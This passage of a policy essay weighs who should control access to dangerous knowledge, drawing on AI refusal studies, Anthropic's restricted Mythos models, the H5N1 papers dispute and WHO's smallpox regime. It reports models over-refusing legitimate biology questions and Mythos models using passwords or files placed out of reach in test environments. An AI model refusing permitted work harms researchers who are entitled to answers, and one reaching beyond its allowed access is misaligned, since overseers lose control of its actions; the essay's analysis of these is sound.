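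- *Biomedical DURC* (149 questions), where the initials stand for "dual-use research of concern", covers laboratory methods that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. Models should answer verified researchers and refuse the general public.
- *Related Biology* (144 questions) covers harmless subjects and general facts about risky ones. Models should answer everyone.

Marshall and colleagues then put all the questions to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each, as an ordinary user might. For such a user, a model should refuse everything in the first two sets and answer everything in the last. The models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the questions in the first two sets. The top scorer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3 per cent of the questions it should have answered. Most of its mistakes were on questions close to the boundary, which a legitimate virologist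 is likely to ask. Anthropic's models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A catalogue restricted in the same way would withhold explanations of how a technology works as well as instructions for producing it.

Tiers would correct only some of the filters' errors. Verification would help the virologist with questions about methods, but the model would still refuse harmless questions that it misclassifies as catastrophic. Marshall and colleagues also didn't test whether an impostor could pass as a verified researcher, and a tiered system depends on catching impostors.

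Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models within weeks. The refusal rate on the first two sets rose by 28 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and by 12 for xAI's Grok 4.20, and barely moved for Claude Opus 4.8. This confirms that developers can quickly change what a model reveals, but they can loosen the rules as easily as tighten them, and can do either without a public hearing. Because an attacker can take a question to whichever model refuses least, one strict developer offers little protection unless the others are strict too.

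Anthropic has also tried sharing a model's defensive benefits without giving direct access to the model. It argues that the riskiest behaviour comes from users who can type whatever they like, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a finished product, such as a repair. In August 2026 it began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, through a tool that lists flaws and suggests fixes but doesn't let users prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

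This is close to the ideal for a catalogue, since most people need protection from a threat but don't need to know how it works. It works well for software because a customer can hand over code and get back a fix. It would work less well for a pathogen, because the people who manufacture a vaccine and test it on volunteers would need to know a good deal about the pathogen.

### Bengio's objection

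Ten days after Glasswing began, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He asked about the companies and countries without access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reports that the Bank of England had to press Anthropic to let British banks in. She also writes that the first partners were all American technology firms. That is nearly right, but the Eclipse Foundation, which looks after open-source software, says it took part from the start and was the only member legally based in Europe.

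Bengio wants governments to set up an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the development and release of advanced models. He also wants an international commitment, since attackers won't limit themselves to American targets.

A defender of Anthropic could say that the company only declined to sell a product, as firms often do. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If so, British banks would have faced the danger anyway, and Glasswing gave some defenders a head start that nobody would otherwise have had. In the terms of Buchanan and Keohane, the banks would have to show that Anthropic owed them access. But this defence depends on Anthropic not having contributed to the danger. If its own progress pushes its rivals to build such models sooner, it is choosing whom to protect from a threat it helped to create, and the people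 it leaves out have a real complaint. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's progress speeds up its rivals.

Even if Anthropic owed nobody access, part of Bengio's objection would hold. A company that chose perfectly would still be accountable mainly to its owners and customers, and a hospital it excluded is neither an owner nor a customer. Bengio wasn't claiming that Anthropic chose badly.

Anthropic's first reply is that it no longer decides everything alone. It expands Glasswing in collaboration with the US government, which also helps to review applications for Specialized Access. In October it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can demand narrow redactions,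 which METR may dispute in public. This is more scrutiny than most companies accept. But Anthropic chose METR itself, METR assesses risks and safety practices rather than hearing appeals from rejected applicants, and the US government's involvement doesn't answer the objection about other governments.

The other reply is that the restriction is temporary. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It said it was working to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

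Events have partly supported this. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but it blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and passes those requests to a less capable model. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor with no loss of safety, though only the company has the data to check this. Verified organisations and individuals can use Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Data Ingenious, a software company in Jaipur, says it has access, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). Biologists have waited longer. In August Anthropic was still keeping them on its older Opus models while it built an access programme with the US government, and it has since expanded that programme. OpenAI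 has also added more access restrictions, and organisations in the Red tier need further approval to use its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

The restriction on any one model has been fairly short, but the companies have remained the gatekeepers and have a new decision to make with each model. They also have to keep control of the models themselves, which, unlike a printed catalogue, can act outside the limits set for them. In deliberately weakened test environments, Mythos 5 used passwords or files that were supposed to be out of its reach in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent.

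A promise to restrict access only temporarily also suits software much better than a catalogue. A browser flaw stops being dangerous soon after everyone installs the fix, so a head start of a few months for defenders can be very valuable. A pathogen recipe might stay dangerous for decades, and a company that withheld it for that long could hardly call the restriction temporary.

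## The case for scientists and their academies

When an entry stays dangerous for decades, someone needs to reassess the danger every few years. An official can see that the entry on zip rot is alarming, but it takes a chemist to judge whether the crystal would grow on ordinary brass and whether a recent journal article has already revealed the mechanism.

Even experts get this wrong when nobody can check their work. In 2013 researchers identified what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that regularly appears on official lists of dangerous agents. They withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that withholding it also severely limited the number of laboratories that could look for an antitoxin. When other laboratories got samples of the bacterium,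 they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. A gatekeeper with no scientists to consult would have kept restricting the entry in the belief that no antitoxin worked.

Scientists also cooperate across borders, including with countries that have hardly any rules of their own. Daniel Gerstein of the US Department of Homeland Security told senators that, in one analysis of 87 countries, very few even had a legal definition of the pathogens that need special control (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012).

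Scientists have also sometimes held back without being ordered to. In 1974, after biologists had first copied recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) in bacteria, scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. They met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and concluded that the research should proceed under strict guidelines. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, summarises these events. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told the same Senate hearing that the principles of the 1970s had spread around the world although nobody could enforce them.

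Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to do experiments more carefully, but weaker evidence that they can keep a secret, because the participants were deciding how to do the research and not who could read the results. The halt was also temporary, so scientists delayed their discoveries but did not have to give up publishing for good.

### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 dispute tested whether scientists could also restrict what other people read. H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result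 by a different method. The NIH had funded both studies. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. A panel under the geneticist Gerald Fink had called for such a board in 2004, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board's members included scientists, lawyers and journal editors. In November 2011 they voted unanimously against publishing the papers in full. They recommended redacted versions instead by a split vote, the board's acting chair told the Senate (Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*). The redacted papers would include the general conclusions but not the details that would let someone repeat the work.

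On 20 December the government passed this advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. It also promised to find a secure way to give the missing details to people who legitimately needed them. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) contains the statements from this period. At first the scientists cooperated. On 20 January 2012 the authors and other flu researchers suspended this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the journals held the papers back. On 31 January the board's members explained their reasons in *Science*, calling the dispute "another Asilomar-type moment".

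The secure system for sharing the details was never set up. On 16 and 17 February the World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 participants in Geneva, some from countries where H5N1 was circulating, and let them read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security. Such a system would have needed admission criteria, an organisation to run it, a safe way to send the material, and some assurance that recipients would keep it confidential. The participants didn't think anyone could set this up quickly across so many countries' laws. Some added that the methods weren't new, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what the redactions had removed. The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers and preferred full disclosure, after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety.

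Keim and Fauci didn't support the call for full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*. But on 29 and 30 March the board met again, read revised versions of the papers, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials. This time the members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had clarified some of the science.

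According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority of the board thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect public health, and would cooperate less. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help an attacker, and that flu monitoring systems could not yet make much use of it.

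On 20 April the NIH director announced that he and the health secretary accepted the new advice, Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*. The papers came out in May and June, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. The American debate had surprised its officials, who saw an export licence as their only instrument, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, as CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported, although he risked up to six years in prison. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012.

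Erasmus went to court over the principle. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015, on 15 July according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) or on 22 June according to the slides. The appeal court held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had already applied for a licence and received it. Its decision therefore left open whether the Dutch government may require a licence to publish research.

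### Missing machinery and disputed authority

The board wanted to keep the details from the public but share them with flu laboratories. Its redaction plan failed mostly because no system existed for sharing them selectively. The WHO meeting therefore had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one, and it chose to tell everyone because monitoring a dangerous virus seemed too urgent for secrecy.

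There was also no system for reviewing such research early. The board received the papers in October 2011, when the experiments were over and the journals were waiting, and Keim told the senators that reviewing them took more work than the time allowed. After the WHO meeting in February, the biologist Richard Ebright said many flu researchers had already seen the papers, so restricting them would achieve little, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

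Better procedures would not have settled who had the authority to decide. The board could only advise the US government, and the WHO meeting could only state a preference. The lawyer David Fidler observed that the meeting hadn't broken the deadlock, because American officials still disagreed. A Dutch spokesman said his government would give weight to the board's view but decide for itself.

If the Americans had built a secure system for sharing the details, the argument would probably have moved on to who controlled it. Countries where H5N1 circulated had supplied the viruses. In 2011, after Indonesia had for a time refused to share its samples, the WHO's members agreed that countries that supply viruses should share in the benefits of the research. That December, the WHO complained that the two studies might undermine the agreement. Scientists in one of those countries could reasonably have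 asked why a board in Washington should decide whether they could read about a virus their own country had supplied.

The keepers of a catalogue could avoid the first kind of failure by setting up controlled access and having authors agree to secrecy before anyone wrote an entry. Fouchier had made no such agreement, and he had already described his result at a conference. The second kind of failure would be harder to avoid, because a catalogue that covered many technologies would concern even more governments. Controlled access also takes a long time to set up. The board asked the US government in March 2012 to quickly develop a system for it, and Bloomfield and colleagues were still proposing one for pathogen data in 2026.

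### When the most optimistic group decides

A norm of restraint has another weakness, even if every scientist is careful and honest. Suppose ten laboratories independently discover the mechanism of zip rot, and any of them can publish it. Publication would do a net harm of 1 on some scale. Each laboratory estimates the effect with a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if it estimates a net benefit.

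A single laboratory would make that mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.841^10, or about 18 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 82 per cent. In effect, the most optimistic laboratory decides, and on average it would estimate that this harmful publication does a net good of about 0.5.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They proposed a principle of conformity, under which each member of such a group should give some weight to what the others think before acting alone. A vote is one way to do this. If the ten laboratories published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistake in this example would fall from 82 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

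These figures assume that the errors are independent. Scientists who trained in the same field and read the same journals tend to make the same errors, so a vote among them corrects less than calculated. But the curse is also weaker among people who think alike, since ten laboratories that always agree are no more likely to publish than one.

The same arithmetic applies when any one laboratory can stop the others. If publication had a net benefit of 1 and all ten laboratories had to consent, there would be an 82 per cent chance that at least one would wrongly refuse. A gatekeeper who requires unanimous approval from many experts will therefore withhold too much, even if each expert is unbiased.

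Something like the curse happens in practice. Michael Imperiale, a virologist and one of the first members of the NSABB, has described how researchers get around a strict journal by trying others until one accepts the paper. The most permissive editor then makes the decision. Lewis and colleagues describe a related case from 2001, when Australian researchers published an unexpected and worrying result about mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The Australian government judged that publishing was safer, partly because another group might otherwise get the same result unprepared. Stories also circulated about researchers elsewhere who got surprising and potentially hazardous results and threw out their virus stocks.

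The board's vote on Fouchier's paper put something like conformity into practice by replacing one author's judgement with that of 18 people. Some opponents of publication outside the board also deferred to the process. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, told the senators that he remained concerned but recognised that the decision had been made. Nobody was obliged to defer, however, and the vote worked only because the authors and journals had agreed to wait for it.

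### Procedures since the dispute

Lewis and colleagues offer three principles for deciding what to disclose. Researchers should try to predict a hazard before they do the work, ask how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones.

The second principle depends on who the attackers are. Sharing an easily discovered fact does little harm and helps defenders if the attackers are few and highly skilled, because they could discover it themselves. It may be more dangerous if they are many and unskilled, because most of them might never discover it. Lewis and colleagues also suggest thinking of a dangerous project as a puzzle. The hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to reveal, and any piece becomes more hazardous as the others become known. A gatekeeper would therefore have to keep reading the literature and regrade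 a catalogue entry whenever someone published a related piece.

The third principle can give conflicting answers. In the H5N1 case, Lewis and colleagues treat nature as one of the bad actors, since the virus could evolve on its own to spread between people. Withholding details that would help a terrorist would also hinder the people watching for a natural pandemic.

Lewis and colleagues also cite a case of what Bostrom would call an attention hazard. When the Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons, Japan learned that those powers thought such weapons useful and was inspired to develop its own. A gatekeeper who consulted scientists widely about a catalogue entry would run a small version of this risk each time.

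Few of these ideas have become routine. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop at which Imperiale described a committee that the American Society for Microbiology created after the H5N1 dispute. The committee reviews worrying papers submitted to the society's journals. It has asked authors for changes, but no paper has yet been rejected over safety or security. That could mean either that very few dangerous papers arrive or that the committee finds it hard to say no.

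Imperiale thinks that review at publication comes "way too late". Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press was more willing to use journals as gatekeepers, but wanted a process for knowing what to worry about. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, which stores research data, thought that tiers of access would be fairly easy to build but that it would be difficult to decide who should be responsible for them, and she didn't think it should be the researchers. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that tiers would work for tools such as biological design systems, because a person either has the tool or doesn't, and the developer loses control once anybody has it.

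RAND's working paper proposes starting the review earlier. Project leaders would assess information hazards while drafting a proposal, early in the project and at the end. They would score probability and impact on five-point scales, and the combined score would determine how much they could publish. Managers and an independent review body would check the assessments. The paper concedes that this relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short.

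The most detailed procedure for a single decision comes from Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie wrote it for AI safety researchers who want to withhold part of their results, but it would suit a catalogue with few changes. A committee reviews each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. The members must complete and sign a template with five parts:

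- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
- which of four levels of disclosure applies, from full publication to delayed release
- a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants secrecy.

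The committee then publishes a log entry that gives the level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the members' names. For zip rot, the entry might list a mechanism and a method as withheld, give a review date two years away, and name the members who signed. Anyone could challenge a restriction for being too broad or for outlasting its review date, or challenge the committee for not being independent enough. A fresh committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would hear the challenge.

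But the challenger couldn't see the threat model, so she would have to use the log alone to argue that it was wrong. The people keeping a catalogue's log would also have to choose between hiding an entry's name and letting outsiders appeal.

The committee is also less independent than it sounds. It includes the researcher whose work is under review, and up to half of an appeal committee can be people who made the original decision. In a company, the internal safety team can sometimes replace the outside expert, although Navaie requires a named outside reviewer when the research claims to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

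### Judging their own field

Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member who disagreed with the board's reversal, wrote a confidential letter to the NIH that soon leaked. He complained of a bias towards finding a way "to get out of this difficult situation" rather than weighing the risks and benefits. The main witnesses at the March meeting had been the authors and a third researcher who collaborated with both teams. The NIH, which had funded the experiments, also managed and supported the board that was judging them.

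Keim conceded to the senators that the witnesses had a conflict of interest, but he said that scientists spend their careers criticising each other's data, and that the board had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. He also said that the board included infectious-disease researchers but was outside the small community that works on flu and independent of the agencies that fund it. The board's record gives him some support, because a captured panel would not have begun by voting unanimously against publishing work that the NIH had paid for.

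Scientists are less reliably critical in fields that don't reward criticism. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the result is relevant because a catalogue of future AI dangers would rely on experts from that field.

Scientists may also know a great deal about a pathogen but little about how anyone might misuse it. Imperiale told the 2025 workshop that, like most biologists, he hadn't known about the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the NSABB. A mixed panel would help with this, and with scientists' loyalty to their field. The NSABB already had lawyers and public health experts, and a catalogue's committee could add people with security experience or from the places an attack would hit first.

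Most board members could not check the evidence behind their classified briefing, and a mixed panel would not fix that problem. Intelligence officials suggested that publishing the papers carried little extra risk and that withholding them would have serious political consequences. They gave the briefing at the "secret" level and told the board that the evidence had a higher classification. Keim told the senators that this assessment greatly affected the members' decisions, although most of them were academics who "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith".

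Osterholm criticised the briefing, and Fauci replied that he trusted the Director of National Intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know. The officials may well have been right, but the board's scientists, who had the expertise to test Fouchier's claims about his virus, had no comparable means of testing the government's claims about who might use it.

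## The case for an international body

The NSABB's members had to trust their threat briefing without checking it, because it came from one government and they had nobody else to ask. A committee drawn from several countries could ask a second intelligence service the same question, and would learn something even if the answers conflicted.

The main argument for an international body is that a leak could harm people outside the country that keeps the catalogue. A pandemic that began with a leaked entry would kill people whose governments had never seen the entry or had a chance to object to its release. Those people have as good a claim to a say in who reads the catalogue as that country's citizens do, but a national gatekeeper probably wouldn't give their claim much weight.

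If an international body controlled access, no single state or firm would have sole control. ENISA waited longer for Mythos partly because a US directive barred foreigners from the model. An international body would also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If ten governments each keep a catalogue, the most permissive government in effect decides for everyone, as the most optimistic laboratory did with zip rot.

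But states can help decide who reads an entry without reading it themselves. If one official from each of the UN's 193 member states read an entry, even a 0.1 per cent risk of a leak per reader would make the chance of at least one leak about 18 per cent. A sensible international body would therefore let many states help write the rules while allowing very few people to read the entries. The World Health Organization has governed the last known stocks of smallpox virus in roughly this way since 1999.

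### Two freezers and a committee

Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of the people it infected, until a WHO vaccination campaign wiped it out in the 1970s. The virus survived in laboratory freezers. In a 1975 survey, 74 laboratories reported having samples, and in 1978 an accident at the University of Birmingham infected two people and killed one. *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*, by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker, describes how the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, then urged countries to destroy their stocks or hand them over. Since 1983 only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a Russian state laboratory, now the Vector centre in Siberia, have been authorised to keep the virus.

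The Assembly sets the conditions for research on the live smallpox virus. Under its 1999 resolution, projects must directly benefit public health, scientists must publish the results or a summary, and every member state should get fair access to the resulting drugs, vaccines and tests. An advisory committee reviews each proposed experiment. Only scientists in the two maximum-containment laboratories handle the virus, while the defences are meant to go to everyone. Whoever controls access to a catalogue would want a similar arrangement. In 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox.

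As of April 2026, WHO lists a chair from a British defence laboratory, 16 members, and one representative from each repository on the committee. Excluding the representatives, 13 of the 17 people work in rich countries, three of them in the United States, and one works in Africa. The balance was already a source of complaint in 2007, when the Assembly called for a review of the membership to bring in more experts from developing countries and to exclude conflicts of interest. *WHA Agrees on “Major Review” of Smallpox Virus Research* (Lim, 2007) reported complaints that the committee leaned towards scientists with a personal interest in doing smallpox research. Some of this is hard to avoid, because most people who know how to handle the virus safely also want to work with it.

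The committee can refuse projects. In 2018 it assessed ten, and WHO's permanent staff then approved them all, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). But in 2014–15 it turned down three American proposals, according to Third World Network's *Dangerous Proposal for “Gain of Function” Modification of Smallpox Virus* (2016), a briefing from a group that campaigns for destroying the stocks. The committee's report didn't describe the three projects. The public learned about one when the scientist behind it talked about the refusal in a documentary.

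The committee's power depends on states choosing to obey. WHO forbids any other laboratory to hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome, but Tucker points out that it cannot enforce this. It can only recommend that countries write the rule into their own law. Lim reported that when Sandia, a US national laboratory, began experiments with synthetic smallpox genes, it claimed that it didn't need WHO's approval because the Assembly's resolutions didn't cover synthetic material. Russia moved its collection from Moscow to Siberia in 1994 without prior approval. WHO also cannot guard stocks that nobody has declared. In 2014 decades-old vials turned up in an American facility outside the system, and six of them held viable virus.

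WHO can at least have the two authorised sites inspected. Independent experts are supposed to visit each one every two years and publish their findings after removing sensitive details. But WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* shows that Vector went more than four and a half years without a visit, from February 2019 to October 2023, a period that included the pandemic.

The most recent inspection is the best evidence that the arrangement has some strength. In January 2026 the United States announced that it had left WHO, which it accused of bowing to the political influence of member states (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). Three months later WHO's inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). The US government may have let them in because Russia accepts the same visits and Washington wants those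 to continue. In 2014 and 2015 staff from each repository observed the other's inspection (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2016), even though the Russian visit took place nine months after Russia annexed Crimea.

### Thirty years of postponement

States have agreed on much less about destroying the smallpox virus. A WHO committee recommended in 1990 that both repositories destroy their stocks by the end of 1993, and the Assembly later set a date in June 1999, but the stocks remained after both dates. People who want to keep the stocks argue that hidden samples elsewhere are the greater danger, and that scientists need the live virus to develop defences against smallpox. Their opponents answer that an accident or a disloyal employee could release the virus from the repositories.

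The debate has changed little since. In 2007 Germany, speaking for the European Union, supported keeping the virus, while Kenya warned that doing so out of fear of terrorism would only encourage others to acquire it. KFF reported that in 2011 the Assembly debated for two days and postponed the decision for three years, rejecting an American proposal to postpone it for five. By 2014 it had failed six times to agree on a date for destroying the virus, according to The Independent, and the chair of the advisory committee said he personally favoured destruction. The committee has since advised by consensus that the repositories should keep the virus. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* records that the Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and will review it by 2029.

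The outcome depended heavily on what the rules prescribed when members couldn't agree. In 1999 the United States wanted an open-ended research programme, but India insisted that all work with the live virus stop at the end of 2002 unless the Assembly voted to extend it. Under that condition, a deadlock would have ended the research. In 2002 the Assembly extended the programme indefinitely, and since then deadlock has kept the virus in storage. The rules for a catalogue would also need to specify whether an entry opens or stays shut when members can't agree. If it stays shut, members who prefer secrecy can keep it that way by prolonging the argument.

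The smallpox system is a better model for sharing control than for keeping secrets. People remember a catalogue entry after reading it, whereas visitors to the Atlanta laboratory don't take any virus away with them. The system guards the virus rather than information about it, and the committee has even recommended making the virus's genome sequences public, according to People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*. The IAEA and the OPCW, which inspect nuclear and chemical sites, do keep secrets, but mostly those of the countries they inspect.

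### What today's bodies may read

No existing international body has a mandate to keep a catalogue. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 members who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. Their job is to summarise existing research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, without telling governments what to do. The panel has broad membership but no right to see unpublished material, such as a company's test results or a government's files.

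The international network of AI institutes has the opposite problem. Some of its members test unreleased models, so they see things that no UN panel does. But each institute gets access through its own government's arrangements with companies, and the network itself has no right to read anything. Its ten founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In late 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation", which suggests they see it as a forum for comparing methods.

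IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, is an independent foundation in Geneva that began work in 2024. It provides free software that helps companies selling synthetic DNA spot dangerous orders. IBBIS has shown that it can distribute a defence, but since anyone can download the software, it hasn't shown that it can decide who reads about a threat. It also can't compel companies to screen their orders.

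A new body could combine the UN panel's breadth with the institutes' technical skill, but states would have to give it the right to read the catalogues, a right that none of the three has.

### How an access committee could work

Suppose an assembly of states writes the admission rules but never sees a catalogue entry. It appoints 21 people for a single fixed term, so that nobody depends on a government for reappointment. Seven come from countries whose laboratories could build the technologies in the catalogue, seven come from countries whose laboratories could not, and seven are scientists and security specialists of any nationality. No country has more than two seats.

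The committee would have no police, so governments would have to vet applicants. An applicant's own government would check her record, and a second government would check whatever it could, because a state with a secret weapons programme would vouch for its own chemists. Every participating state would first have to make leaking an entry a crime under its own law, so that no laboratory could argue its way around the rules as Sandia did.

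A panel of seven would hear each application, and admitting an applicant would take four votes. This size balances the risk of wrong decisions against the risk of leaks. If each member independently gets a case wrong 16 per cent of the time, as each laboratory did in the zip-rot example, a five-member panel deciding by majority would err about 3 per cent of the time and a seven-member panel about 1.5 per cent. A larger panel would err less often, but every extra member is another person who has read the entry and could leak it. Requiring all seven to agree would wrongly turn away about 70 per cent of deserving applicants.

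Five members would make a quorum. Anyone who missed two hearings would be replaced by someone drawn by lot, so that a group could not block an application by staying away. Members would stand aside if the applicant came from their country, had worked with them, or competed with them for funding. In a small field that might remove half the panel, which is one reason for appointing 21 people rather than seven.

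Suppose a chemist in Ghana wants to read the mechanism of zip rot so she can choose between two waxes. The panel would first ask whether she needs to read it. If testing the waxes in a trusted research environment would be enough, the panel would offer her that. If the panel refused her altogether, it would tell her which admission rule she had failed to meet, and she could appeal to seven members who hadn't heard the case. The appeal would double the number of people who had read the entry because of her request. A permanent advocate with access to the catalogue would also apply on behalf of defenders who don't know an entry concerns them.

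### Against the standard for legitimacy

Such a committee would do well on consent in Buchanan and Keohane's test, because democratic states would join voluntarily and could leave, and people in countries without an AI company or advanced laboratory would have some representation. It would also easily meet the test's standard of minimal moral acceptability.

The smallpox regime shows how an international body might perform on the other conditions. The comparative benefit of WHO's involvement is fairly clear for inspections, since Russia and the United States would hardly have let each other's staff observe without WHO as an intermediary. It is less clear for the drugs and vaccines, because both countries had their own reasons to develop them.

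The record on integrity is mixed. The Assembly's 2002 resolution authorised "further, temporary, retention" of the smallpox virus, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), and the virus is still being kept. Iran complained in 2007 that temporary retention was becoming almost permanent. WHO's defenders can reply that member states debated each extension in the open, which is better than quietly breaking the rules. But the promised end date has meant little, and a promise to reopen a catalogue's entries after ten years could easily be put off in the same way.

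The smallpox regime does best on openness to challenge. The committee reports every year to an assembly that can overrule it, and campaigners know enough about its members and decisions to criticise both. In 2007 Thailand wanted WHO to publish the inspection reports in full. The Secretariat replied that terrorists might use them, and the Assembly settled on publication with sensitive parts removed. A catalogue would need a similar compromise. Its weakness is that the committee can leave out details that an outsider would need to judge a decision, as with the three refused projects.

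### Vetoes, delays and suspects

Tucker saw a problem with admitting more countries. WHO would have to consider a request from any state that wanted its scientists to work with the smallpox samples it had handed over, but each additional scientist would raise the risk of an accident or theft. When WHO surveyed such states in 2007, one of the seven that replied still claimed ownership of its samples. Small panels reduce the risk but can't remove it. A state that contributed an entry to a catalogue would also have a strong argument for seeing it again.

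An international body need not give the great powers a formal veto. The World Health Assembly usually decides by consensus but sometimes votes, and it approved the intensified smallpox eradication campaign in 1966 by a margin of two votes, according to RFE/RL. But an outvoted power can leave and take its knowledge with it. Losing access to other states' entries might deter a middle power from leaving, but it would be a weak threat against the United States or China, either of which could probably compile a better catalogue alone.

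Whether an international body would be too slow depends on what is in the catalogue. The smallpox committee meets about once a year, which would be far too slow for a browser flaw but matters much less for a pathogen recipe. An emergency panel could handle urgent requests if its members were already vetted and on call.

The hardest objection is that some members would themselves be suspected of weapons work. In 1992 Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected and told the CIA that the Soviet Union had made several tons of smallpox as a weapon, with Vector directly involved. Vector is now one of the two authorised smallpox repositories, and its director general sits with the committee as its representative. One reply is that a suspect who accepts inspections is better than one who accepts none, though inspectors see only the declared site. Another is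 that a state capable of building a weapon already knows most of what a catalogue entry would tell it.

That second reply works for the mechanism and the method, but not for the defence, because a state with a secret programme would learn a lot from a list of dangers that nobody else can yet stop. This is a good reason to keep the gaps in each country's defences out of any shared catalogue, and to stop any state from picking who sits on a particular panel.

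Rivals currently seem willing to accept much less than a shared reading room. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel lets each government describe an accident in its own words after it has happened, but doesn't require either to share what its scientists think could go wrong next. An access committee that included both countries would probably have to start with the defence layer, because each country gains if the other is protected against a pandemic, and move on to the mechanisms once it had earned trust.

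## The case for having no gatekeeper

A government board, an AI company, a panel of scientists or an international committee could each choose readers badly. Some people conclude that nobody should choose. One way to avoid choosing is to publish the whole catalogue. Another is to build a list that a computer can check but nobody can read.

### Publishing everything

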